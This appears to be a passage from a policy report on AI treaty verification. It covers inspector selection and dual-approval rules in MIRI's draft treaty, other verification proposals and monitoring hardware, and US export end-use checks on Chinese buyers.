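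Selection can also leave enough inspectors in total but too few specialists. Suppose 20 of the 80 candidates are specialists. The inspected party approves 40 candidates, including only 4 specialists, and the requesting party approves 40, including 15 specialists. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, about 18 people remain, close to the 20 in the simple calculation, but only 3 of them are specialists. Iran and the IAEA disagreed in 2023 over this difference between the number of inspectors and their skills.

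The team's chance of detecting the violation then depends heavily on how the inspectorate picks from those 18. If it may choose the two best people, the chance is still 0.96. If it must draw two names by lot, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the team will have no specialist about two times in three, and the average chance falls to about 0.72. Lots protect well against favoritism when the candidates have similar skills. When their skills differ, the inspectorate should draw separately within each skill.

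When few people have the necessary skills, requiring both sides to approve an inspector can easily leave nobody to choose. Suppose only 20 people in the world are qualified, and each side has a one-in-four chance of approving any one of them. On average 1.25 candidates would win both approvals, but more than a quarter of the time none would. AI inspectors could be that scarce, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

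A treaty with dual approval therefore needs a default rule for when vetoes have removed every candidate, and each side will use its vetoes with that default in mind. If the default is no inspection, an inspected party with something to hide can prevent one by refusing everyone. If the head of the inspectorate instead picks freely from the original list, refusing everyone no longer stops the inspection, but a requesting party that likes the head's judgment may refuse everyone so that the head chooses. A default that brings in less qualified people would again give a cheating party a reason to refuse the qualified ones.

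Arbitration agencies avoid the problem by limiting strikes so that at least one name always remains. An inspectorate could do the same for each skill it needs, for example by letting each side strike no more than a third of the chip specialists. Both sides would have to strike names well before any inspection, because a team that must reach a suspected site within days can't wait for an argument as long as the one in Korea.

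## Would a rule that both sides approve inspectors work in an AI treaty?

A 2025 draft treaty on AI already requires both sides to approve inspectors. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Under Article X, the inspected party and the requesting party must both approve the members of a challenge inspection team. The rule appears in both versions of the treaty: *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025.

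Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* presents their text as only an example. The website's drafters also say they are not well versed in international law. Both versions leave many details to future annexes, so gaps are unsurprising, but negotiators who borrowed the clause would have to fill them.

### What the treaty would ban

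The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so Scher and colleagues set the limits low. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

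A state could cheat by keeping a data center off the list. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the limit for banned training in about 12 days. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so official sales records would miss many chips.

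In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gave a suspected secret data center as the typical reason for a challenge inspection. He called verifying research bans one of the plan's weak points. Challenge inspections would help less with those bans, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can work almost anywhere.

### One clause, two governing bodies

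The two versions share the dual-approval clause but differ on who runs the treaty.

| | Website version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Body that coordinates verification | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body, alongside the parties' own efforts |
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
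| Vote to approve a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Who can be on the team | Agency officials whom both parties approve | Any inspectors whom both parties approve |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the agency's call | Within 24 hours of the Council's call |
| Limit on challenge inspections | 20 a year in a party's territory, unless a majority changes it | 20 a year in a party's territory, unless the Council changes it by consensus |

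In both versions, the coordinating body must work with the parties to maintain standing lists of approved inspectors. *Article X* on the book's website limits the team to agency officials, which makes it an international inspectorate. The paper's version does not include that condition, so an American government official could inspect a Chinese site if China accepted him.

### An American request under the website version

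Suppose the United States suspects that an aluminum smelter in western China is really a data center with 50,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues suggest checking smelters for hidden data centers because smelters use about as much power as a large data center. The United States asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection.

The Council can approve the request, ask for more information or drop it, and Article X sets no deadline for deciding. China has a permanent seat, so it would presumably learn which site the United States suspects and could ask for more evidence to delay the decision. It could also insist that the United States first use the dispute procedure in Article XI, which gives an accused state five days to explain itself. Article X doesn't require this, but China has argued for a similar sequence under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

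China has one of the Council's 15 votes, and Article III of the website version doesn't bar it from voting on an inspection of its own territory. If a majority means eight of the 15 members, China could block the inspection by persuading seven others to vote no, abstain or stay away. It could also prevent a vote by staying away with only five other members, because the Council needs two thirds of its members for a quorum.

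Even if the Council approves the inspection, China can refuse individual inspectors without giving a reason. It might refuse everyone, leaving no team, or refuse only the people who know most about AI hardware. It could also approve the team and then withhold visas, since Article X doesn't require it to issue them.

China must grant access within 24 hours of the agency's call. During that time, officials from the agency or any treaty party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. This is stricter than the chemical treaty, which exempts private cars. These officials do not need approval from both sides, but they would first have to reach western China. Nobody could remove 50,000 chips in a day, but an engineer could easily erase the records of what the chips had been doing or leave with a model's weights on a drive.

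Once the team arrives, China could argue over how much of the site it must open. Article X has no rules on managed access, how long inspectors may stay or which records they may see. It requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to report only what is relevant to the treaty. China could say that the smelter's power records are a commercial secret, and the text provides no quick way to settle the dispute. After the inspectors report, the Council decides by majority whether China broke the treaty, so China can't block that finding alone.

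China might also try to use up the annual limit by having a friendly government request inspections of 20 harmless sites. A majority of the Council would have to approve each inspection, so this is unlikely to work.

### The same request to a Council of two

Under the November 2025 paper, China could block any inspection by voting no, because the Council can call one only by consensus. The Council starts with only the United States and China, and adding members would not help the United States because each new member would have the same veto. China would therefore keep the right to refuse an inspection, a right that states give up under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

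China might still agree, because refusing could be dangerous. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission if there is credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks and military strikes, though they are supposed to be a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions. If the smelter made aluminum, China would have good reason to let inspectors confirm it, but if it hid a data center, China might prefer to refuse and bet that the United States would not attack a nuclear power.

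If China agreed to the visit, it could weaken the inspection in more ways than under the website version. Besides refusing inspectors itself, it could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, apparently including those about the lists. Under the paper's proposal, foreign inspectors might also have less physical access at sensitive declared facilities, and China might claim the same treatment for the smelter. China could probably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, since the Council would need consensus for that too.

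For the two Council members, then, dual approval is the less important veto. Its main use to China would be political, because Beijing could get credit for admitting a team while rejecting its best people.

The clause matters more to states that are not on the Council. If Washington and Beijing agreed to inspect a data center in a smaller country, that country would have no vote on the inspection, and its only formal say, under Article X, would be over who the inspectors were.

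### How the draft departs from the chemical treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their challenge inspections and quote its Article IX on the right to request one, but they don't mention how much they changed. The draft drops the convention's neutral team, so the requesting party can reject inspectors, and citizens of both the requesting and inspected states can serve. The Council must also approve an inspection by vote, whereas under the convention it can only vote to stop one.

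The draft also gives the inspected party more control over the team. It requires approval but doesn't specify whether silence counts as approval, as it does under the chemical weapons treaty. If silence doesn't count, China could keep people off the list by never answering.

Giving the requesting party a say in who inspects partly replaces the convention's ban on citizens of the two states. If the agency proposed a Chinese employee for the inspection of the smelter, the United States could refuse him. Dual approval is also more flexible than a ban, because the two governments can make an exception for someone they both trust.

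That flexibility could matter a lot in AI because so much of the expertise is in two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated how many people do frontier AI research by adding up the contributors that six developers, all American or Chinese companies, had named in announcements and technical reports. They counted 2,708 people and estimated that all the top companies together have about 5,000 researchers. Some of these people are citizens of other countries, but the chemical treaty's rule would still exclude many of the best-qualified candidates whenever the United States and China inspected each other.

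The draft has no equivalent of the chemical treaty's observer. Under the website version, the United States would help choose the team that inspects the smelter and then wait for the team's report. Under the paper's version, it could have one of its own officials on the team, but only if China approved that official.

### What Article X leaves open

The clause is written as if a state has requested the inspection, but in both versions the Council can also propose one itself, based on analysis by the treaty's staff. When it does, there is no requesting party to approve the inspectors. The paper's Article III lets the Council approve challenge inspections, but neither that article nor the website's Article III mentions approving inspectors.

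On one reading, only the inspected party approves the team. A suspected state would then have more control over an inspection prompted by neutral analysts than over one requested by a rival. The Council could instead act as the requesting party, which might work under the website version, where China has one vote of 15. Under the paper, China makes up half of the Council, so it would approve the inspectors of a Chinese site both as the inspected party and as part of the requesting party. The United States could avoid this problem by making its own formal request, but the inspection would then look like an American accusation.

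Article X also has no rule for cases where the two parties' lists of approved inspectors don't overlap. It sets no minimum number of inspectors that a state must approve and no deadline for approving them. A treaty with 100 parties has 9,900 possible pairs of a requesting party and an inspected party, and each pair needs a full team that both accept. Without one, the inspected party must still open the site within 24 hours, but nobody is eligible to enter it.

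Under Article III, the Director-General could fix this in advance by proposing new protocols for carrying out Article X that include a minimum list or a fallback team. A majority of the Council could adopt them under the website version, but either China or the United States could veto them under the paper's version. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the rules on training limits, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the rules on choosing inspectors.

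Neither article addresses whether a state can withdraw its approval after it learns of an inspection. The standing lists suggest that approval comes well beforehand. But the treaty requires inspectors "who are approved" by both parties, and China could argue that this means approved on the day they arrive. It would then have 24 hours to read the names and remove anyone it feared. The chemical treaty prevents this by banning removals after notice, and the drafters could have copied that rule without giving up dual approval.

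### Why both governments might want the rule

The best argument for dual approval is that both governments have to believe the inspectors' findings, and under this treaty disbelief could lead to war. Suppose the inspectors report that the smelter makes aluminum. The United States would find it harder to dismiss the report and bomb the building anyway if it had approved every inspector. If the inspectors found a data center instead, China could not easily claim that its enemies had picked the team. Both governments might also believe neutral inspectors, but only if they trusted the official who chose them.

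Dual approval also gives the inspected party some protection against theft. The paper bars inspectors from taking storage devices out of declared training sites, but Article X has no such rule for challenge inspections, so a government worried about its model weights will want to know who the inspectors are.

The rule might also do less harm in an AI treaty than in nuclear or chemical inspections. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone who walks into a large data center can tell what it is from the server racks and cooling equipment. Inspectors would not have to work out how the owner had used the chips, because any undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is a violation. If China rejected every chip specialist, a team of generalists could still report that a supposed smelter was full of servers.

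Generalist inspectors would be much less useful at a declared data center. An inspector there might have to distinguish a banned training run from a permitted use, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model. That could mean checking how the chips are connected or rerunning part of a computation to see whether the owner's records are accurate. Replacing specialists with generalists could then greatly increase the chance of missing a violation, as in the earlier calculations.

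### What could go wrong

The draft's main weakness is that a dispute over inspectors delays or prevents the inspection, which helps a state that is cheating. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that 50,000 H100s would pass the limit for banned training in less than six hours, so an inspection could not stop such a run even if everyone followed the timetable. An inspection might interrupt a larger run, since the same chips would need a little over three weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. Even a dispute much shorter than the one in Korea would give China time to finish training and move the weights elsewhere, though the chips would remain as evidence.

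Under the draft, a state also faces very few consequences for refusing inspectors. Article X doesn't make it a violation to reject every proposed inspector or require anyone to report the refusals to the other parties. But under the chemical treaty and the IAEA agreements, the head of the inspectorate can refer harmful refusals to a council of states.

The requesting party could abuse the rule too. An American government that wanted a confrontation could refuse every inspector China accepted, then publicly accuse China of keeping inspectors out. It could cite the failed inspection to justify sanctions or even an attack. China would blame the United States, and other governments would have no official record of which side had refused which inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this risk because the requesting party has no veto over the team.

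### Inspectors whom the two governments send themselves

The paper partly makes up for these weaknesses by giving the United States and China other ways to check on each other. Under Article IV, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. Under Article IX, the two governments may place auditors in organizations likely to do restricted research, such as former AI laboratories, and may interview researchers, though a researcher's own government may supervise the interview. On the book's website, *Article IX* assigns the audits and interviews to the international agency instead.

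Under the paper's Article X, each of the two governments also runs its own verification effort, building on its intelligence services. The Coalition Technical Body must give both governments all the information it receives or produces, including inspection results.

Dual approval works better for training runs than for challenge inspections, because a Chinese training run can't start if the American inspector refuses to approve it, but a suspected site stays closed if China refuses to approve an American request or the inspectors for it. Stopping is the safer default, and Article VII applies it to declared data centers, where the owner must switch off its chips if the technical body can't be confident about their use. Even there, China could veto the technical body's decision under the paper.

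The auditors and resident inspectors would work only at sites and organizations that the treaty authorities already know about, so they could not look inside the smelter, though they might still find clues. Article IX allows the authorities to track where AI researchers work, and an auditor might notice that 50 chip engineers had left a Chinese company for an unknown employer. The United States could use such evidence to support a request or to judge whether a clean report was believable, but it would still need China's consent to inspect the smelter.

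The paper doesn't give the host government any right to approve or reject these auditors and resident inspectors. China could therefore vet the team that visited the smelter for a few days, but not the Americans who reviewed training code at its laboratories. Under START I, by contrast, resident monitors were easier to reject than inspectors on short visits. China would probably demand a similar right to reject auditors before it let Americans into its AI companies, and the United States would want the same right over Chinese auditors.

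The technical body may not withhold anything it has from the American or Chinese government, so even if China kept every American off the team at the smelter, the team's findings would still go to American intelligence. Article X tells inspectors to pass only pertinent information to the Council, but China's secrets would be safe only if the inspectors left them out of what they gave the technical body. China would therefore have even more reason to be selective about who the inspectors were.

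## Who would inspect AI data centers under other proposals?

MIRI's draft treaty has an incomplete rule for approving inspectors, and several other proposals have none. Researchers have worked out in some detail what an inspection could find in an AI data center, but they have written much less about who would employ the inspectors or whether the inspected state could refuse them.

In an early paper on the subject, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed visits to data centers, chip factories and AI developers by "national or international inspectors". A Chinese data center might therefore have to admit American officials or the staff of an international agency. The paper left the institution's design, including how it would divide power among states, to later research.

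*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, and a separate agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation. If the agency withdrew certification from states that refused its inspectors, those states could lose access to imported advanced chips. The threat would work much better against a country that imports its chips than against the United States, whose companies design the leading ones.

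### Inspectors and assessors

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, takes no position on whether an AI agreement needs an international institution, but it describes several possible arrangements. In one, a state's own regulator could check its data centers, while an international body judged only whether the state had written the agreed rules into its law. The inspectors would work for the inspected state, which would ease its fear of spying but give its rivals little reason to believe the findings. States could also send groups of experts to review each other, as they already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

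Harack and colleagues distinguish inspectors from assessors. An inspector walks through a data center, checks the building, counts the hardware and sees how it is connected. An assessor works in a tightly controlled facility and judges whether code, training data or a model complies with the agreement.

They think an inspector using only human senses would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because what is visible in a data center is mostly what the inspector came to check. This seems right as long as the host makes sure inspectors carry no recording devices, since the most valuable secrets are computer files. An assessor is a bigger risk because the two sides can't erase a person's memory after a check, as they can a computer's.

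The study suggests putting assessors in a data center in a neutral country, where both sides would check the hardware, security and staff. Nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed. The inspected party would approve what each assessor could see, and the assessor would report only whether that party complied. One suggested way to send this answer is a flag visible from outside the building.

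This comes close to dual approval, because each side could presumably reject staff it distrusted. It protects secrets well but makes the choice of assessor more important. A government that receives only a yes or no can't look for gaps in the reasoning, as it could with a full inspection report, so it has to rely entirely on the assessor's skill and honesty.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, describes a simpler job for international inspectors. They could count the chips at declared data centers, check a random sample against a registry and set up cameras to make sure that chips don't leave. Governments could start this immediately, whereas chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away. The report also favors moving chips into fewer data centers and fewer countries, so that fewer inspectors would be needed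 and fewer governments could object to them.

Baker and colleagues give visiting inspectors a smaller role. They propose six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Inspections for undeclared clusters would only supplement these layers, as would satellite images and financial audits.

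Baker and colleagues' plan still depends on people whom a state might want to refuse, because someone has to conduct the interviews and both sides have to vet the devices that intercept data. They expect the hardware-based layers to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced substantially, while the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on interviewers, whistleblowers and spies.

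Koopmanschap and Barten compared only the technical mechanisms in eight proposals, and did not cover institutions or objections based on sovereignty. Most of the eight include on-site inspectors, but that does not amount to agreement about whom to send.

### Inspections that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre are more definite about who should employ the inspectors. They conclude from their count of clauses in past treaties that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, modeled on the chemical weapons organization. They don't want to add AI to the IAEA's duties. They don't discuss whether states could refuse the new body's inspectors.

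Most of the checking would happen remotely. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud usage patterns, along with any information companies volunteered. In the Centre's data, institutional inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the network detected an anomaly or a state requested an inspection.

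A sufficiently suspicious reading would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Syria, which had Russia's support, fits this explanation. But no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even of an unprotected state, so protection can be only part of the reason. An automatic trigger would also address other deterrents, because no government would have to reveal its intelligence or risk retaliation.

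The main difficulty is false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that, in cooperative settings, identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work.

Suppose the network checks 1,000 honest data centers every month and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. It would produce about 120 false alarms a year. If it also caught one real violation a year, fewer than one inspection in a hundred would find anything. Each inspection would be less insulting because inspections would be frequent, but the inspectorate would need enough staff for more than a hundred short-notice visits a year. It could require stronger evidence before sending a team, but it would then miss more violations.

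Analysts would also have to decide what counts as suspicious, and governments would probably argue about who those analysts should be. Much of the data would come from the states under suspicion. A government could falsify its grid figures or run a secret data center from its own power plant, and its activity might never be flagged.

Automatic triggers can start an inspection, but they don't determine who the inspectors are. Under a dual-approval rule, there would be no one to give the second approval, as happens under MIRI's draft when the Council itself proposes an inspection. The inspected party could still object to the best specialists. Automatic triggers therefore fit better with neutral teams like those used under the chemical weapons treaty.

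### Who could do the work?

Few people can judge what a large AI cluster is doing, and AI companies pay them very well. The Centre estimates that senior frontier AI engineers earn at least $500,000 a year, nearly four times the $130,000 that the best-paid nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn. Existing inspectorates recruit from fields with fewer private employers, so they have not had to compete with salaries this high.

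Paying inspectors competitive salaries would cost little compared with the data centers. The chemical weapons organization has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Paying 100 AI inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, roughly the price of 1,600 H100 chips in 2025. It may be harder to persuade governments to pay inspectors several times as much as other international officials.

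Money would not solve the problem of inspectors' past employers. People who have run large AI clusters mostly did so for the companies that inspectors would visit, for those companies' competitors, or for governments. Suppose the United States requested an inspection in China, and one of the proposed inspectors was a Canadian who had spent ten years at an American AI company. The chemical treaty's rule would not exclude her, because it bars only citizens of the two states. START I's closed list of grounds for refusal would not let China refuse her either, because she had not been indicted, convicted or expelled. A new treaty could let states refuse anyone who had recently worked for a competitor, but that might exclude most of the qualified candidates.

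Inspectors also have to think about their next job. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the limit already drives expertise away. An AI inspector with the same limit would know from the start that the inspected companies were likely to be the best-paying future employers, and would therefore have a reason to avoid antagonizing them.

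Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors who see sensitive material might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years afterward. The ban would make bias and leaks less likely but recruitment harder. An engineer who left a $500,000 salary for an inspector's $130,000 would lose about $2.6 million over seven years, before the ban began. Harack and colleagues also mention an extreme option, in which assessors would live and work in isolation for years, but consider it unworkable in most cases.

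Many tasks don't need such people. A trained technician can count chips and compare serial numbers with a registry. There are too many chips to check them all often, since Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data center chips in 2023. Random samples would be enough for most purposes. If an operator had swapped or removed 1 percent of the chips at a large site, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing, and the size of the site would make little difference to that chance.

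An inspectorate could therefore keep its few specialists for questions that technicians can't answer, such as whether the wiring would allow a forbidden training run. That would make each specialist harder to replace, so a state could disrupt inspections more by refusing one or two of them.

### Can equipment replace people whom one side distrusts?

Using a measuring device instead of a human inspector avoids concerns about the inspector's career and nationality, but similar concerns apply to the device's manufacturer. Each side will worry that the other has built a hidden function into the device, a problem with which arms control has some experience.

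Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states approve a list of equipment that inspectors may use. When a team arrives, the host may examine the equipment in the team's presence. It can turn away an item that doesn't match the approved description or lacks the markings and documents that show the Secretariat approved it. The host can strike a person off the inspector list without giving a reason, so it has less freedom to reject equipment than to reject inspectors.

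That check works for familiar laboratory instruments, but someone looking at a finished computer chip can't see everything it does. Specialists in nuclear verification have a method for such devices that relies on random choice. For example, one side builds ten supposedly identical detectors, and the other picks one at random to use and takes the rest away to dismantle. The builder can keep the detector that was used, in case it recorded something secret.

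If the builder has rigged one of the ten detectors, the other side has only a one-in-ten chance of using it. If the builder has rigged two or more, the other side is certain to find at least one when it dismantles the remaining nine. If the other side dismantled only three, the builder would do best to rig two, with about a 13 percent chance that the other side would use one and not find the other.

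Random choice suits advanced chips in one respect. Harack and colleagues note that the methods that might reveal a chip's entire structure would also destroy it, so inspectors could use them on only a sample. Random choice is less useful if dismantling a chip doesn't reveal the tampering. A 2026 review of ways to verify chip manufacturing concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state, which could tamper with the design or alter individual transistors.

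Harack and colleagues propose a joint facility where engineers from both sides work on the equipment at the same time. If the two sides examined a device in turn, whoever had it last could have changed it. They also favor simpler monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips. Factories could make these with older technology that both sides can inspect, perhaps after only several months of focused effort.

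Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Their device would sit on every data cable between an AI cluster and the outside world and compute hashes of the traffic, which are short strings that act as fingerprints. Anyone who has the original data can recompute its hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

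The inspecting side would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The inspecting side could later challenge any hash, and the operator would have to give the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the computation and check it against the operator's declaration. If the operator had changed the data in the meantime, the hash would no longer match.

Each side would supply some of the parts and monitor the parts the other supplied. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without processing it, would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspecting side, so the operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving.

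The device would also block hidden messages. An operator might smuggle out results in the parts of network traffic that can hold arbitrary numbers, so the device would overwrite those parts with random numbers. To generate them, each side's machine would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two so that neither side controlled the result. The device would hold the traffic briefly and release it on a fixed schedule to prevent most signaling through timing.

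The inspecting side could challenge a random sample of records rather than every one. With 3,200 challenges, it would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was.

Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs practical testing and describe a serious leak. A model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could hide information in that variation. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The device stops a cluster from sending out the results of forbidden work unnoticed, but it does not stop the work itself.

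### What people would still have to do on site

The recording device is useful only if all the traffic passes through it. Someone has to check that the operator hasn't laid another cable or hidden a radio transmitter in the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume this physical monitoring is in place and do not try to design it.

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to check all the hardware when monitoring begins, recheck parts of it after repairs or a challenge, and visit at random to run tests that can only be done on site. Repairs could take up a lot of the inspectors' time. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If one in ten required a technician to open a server, somebody would have to watch or recheck the work nine or ten times a day, or rely on cameras instead.

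More advanced chips would not eliminate this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that equipment should reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no device can resist every attack. Someone would still have to check the equipment for signs of tampering. The paper also reports an estimate that chips able to measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even if companies had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, these chips would not be common before late 2031.

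For sites too sensitive for any visitor, Harack and colleagues suggest bringing the hardware to the inspectors. Engineers from both sides would examine a group of AI chips in a joint facility and seal them in a shipping container with monitoring equipment. The inspected party would then move the container to a secret location, and the container would keep sending encrypted evidence of what the chips were doing.

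This would partly address Iran's complaint that inspections can help an attacker choose targets, since the inspectors would never learn where the chips were. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. The sensors might reveal the location, for example by recording exactly when a small earthquake reached the container. A broken chip would have to stay broken unless the container returned for another inspection.

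None of this equipment can monitor an undeclared data center. Satellites, informants or chip sales records might suggest where one is, but people would have to go inside to confirm what it was.

Governments also have to agree on who builds and checks the equipment. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a network monitor that only the other's engineers had examined. A government that wanted to delay could reject one design after another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so a device might be out of date by the time both sides had approved it.

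Still, it should be easier to agree on a device than on a person. A new device contains none of the host's secrets, so long before any inspection, each government can have its own experts examine it without the other side having to approve them. But the people who install and repair the device have to enter the data center, so the host will want a say in who they are.

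## How do today's checks on AI chips and developers handle choice and consent?

American officials already visit Chinese companies to find out what happened to equipment those companies bought from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, calls these visits end-use checks. They cover many goods besides AI chips and require the Chinese government's permission.

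An officer can check a buyer before or after a sale. Before the sale, the officer confirms that the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. After the sale, the officer looks for the goods and asks how the company is using them.

### Who visits, and who has to agree?

BIS chooses its own inspectors. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS checks goods after they ship. Specialists search shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and export control officers then visit the buyers. BIS rates each check favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

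BIS has officers at the US embassy in Beijing, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Because these officers work for the American government, their checks are more like one treaty party inspecting another than like inspection by an international body. However, the officers enforce US export law rather than treaty limits that bind both countries.

China agreed to the checks in 2004, in a document that is still classified. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published some of the document's terms in a report that argues for tougher export controls. The agreement allows only one full-time officer to conduct checks inside China. The United States must request a check within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries it can usually check goods for up to five years. Each check also needs China's approval, and more than 100 days can pass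 between the request and the visit. The committee wants visits to happen within about 24 hours, so that a company has no time to hide a violation.

China has therefore consented to the checks in general but kept its right to refuse a particular visit. The published terms don't include a right to reject officers by name. China has less need for that right because it limits the number of officers and, like any host government, can deny a foreign official a visa.

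China's Ministry of Commerce handles American officials' requests to check buyers. For many controlled goods worth more than $50,000, it also issues the statement about the buyer that an American exporter needs for its license application. The ministry can therefore vouch for a buyer and also keep American officials from checking that buyer.

### How many checks are there?

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, American officers made an average of 55 checks a year between 2016 and 2021 in China, where about 4,000 export licenses were active. At that rate, they could have checked fewer than 1.5 percent of the licenses in a year.

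The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS approved 84 post-shipment checks for mainland China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2020, 84 in 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. That makes 642 checks for about 9.3 million exports, or one for every 14,600. Most of those exports were probably ordinary goods that needed no check, so the ratio makes the coverage look worse than it was.

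The auditors found that 23 of the 642 approved checks never took place. Another 76 stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 of these cases the result was unsatisfactory, but specialists had not put the Chinese companies on an internal watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, who blamed poor supervision and a computer system that couldn't send reminders.

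The United States had failed to make full use of the little access it had, and the auditors did not attribute these lapses to Chinese obstruction. BIS disputed the auditors' conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate but accepted their recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, President Trump signed a law that requires annual reports on export licenses and end-use checks for certain restricted companies, which should also give Congress more regular information.

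### A price for refusing

Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the Senate that by October 2022, China had not allowed a check for more than two years. On October 7, BIS introduced penalties for such delays. Axelrod (2023) explained in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that a foreign government now has 60 days to allow a check that BIS requests. After that, BIS may put the unchecked company on its Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, the company may go on the Entity List.

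The Unverified List is mainly a nuisance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), exporters can't use the usual license exceptions when they sell to a listed company, and they must get a written statement from the company before selling it goods that need no license. The Entity List is much more serious, because exporters generally need a license to sell a listed company any American goods. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it.

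The policy punishes a company for what its government does. A Chinese manufacturer might want the Americans to visit and still lose its suppliers because the ministry didn't schedule the check. BIS accepted this and reworded its rules to cover companies that pose a risk only because their government prevents checks. On the day it announced the policy, BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine others after confirming that they were legitimate.

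The United States could do this without asking an international council to find that China had obstructed inspections, because it was withholding its own exports. The IAEA has no such power over Iran because it has no exports to withhold.

The deadlines still leave enough time to move almost any equipment elsewhere. If BIS requests a check 180 days after a shipment, China can wait until day 240 before the buyer risks the first list and until day 300 before the buyer risks the second.

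### Did cooperation improve?

In the seven months after the announcement, BIS completed more than 90 checks in China. Axelrod told the Senate that the policy had led directly to this improvement. The journalist David Shepardson reported that BIS had removed 25 of 28 entities from the Unverified List after checks in late 2022.

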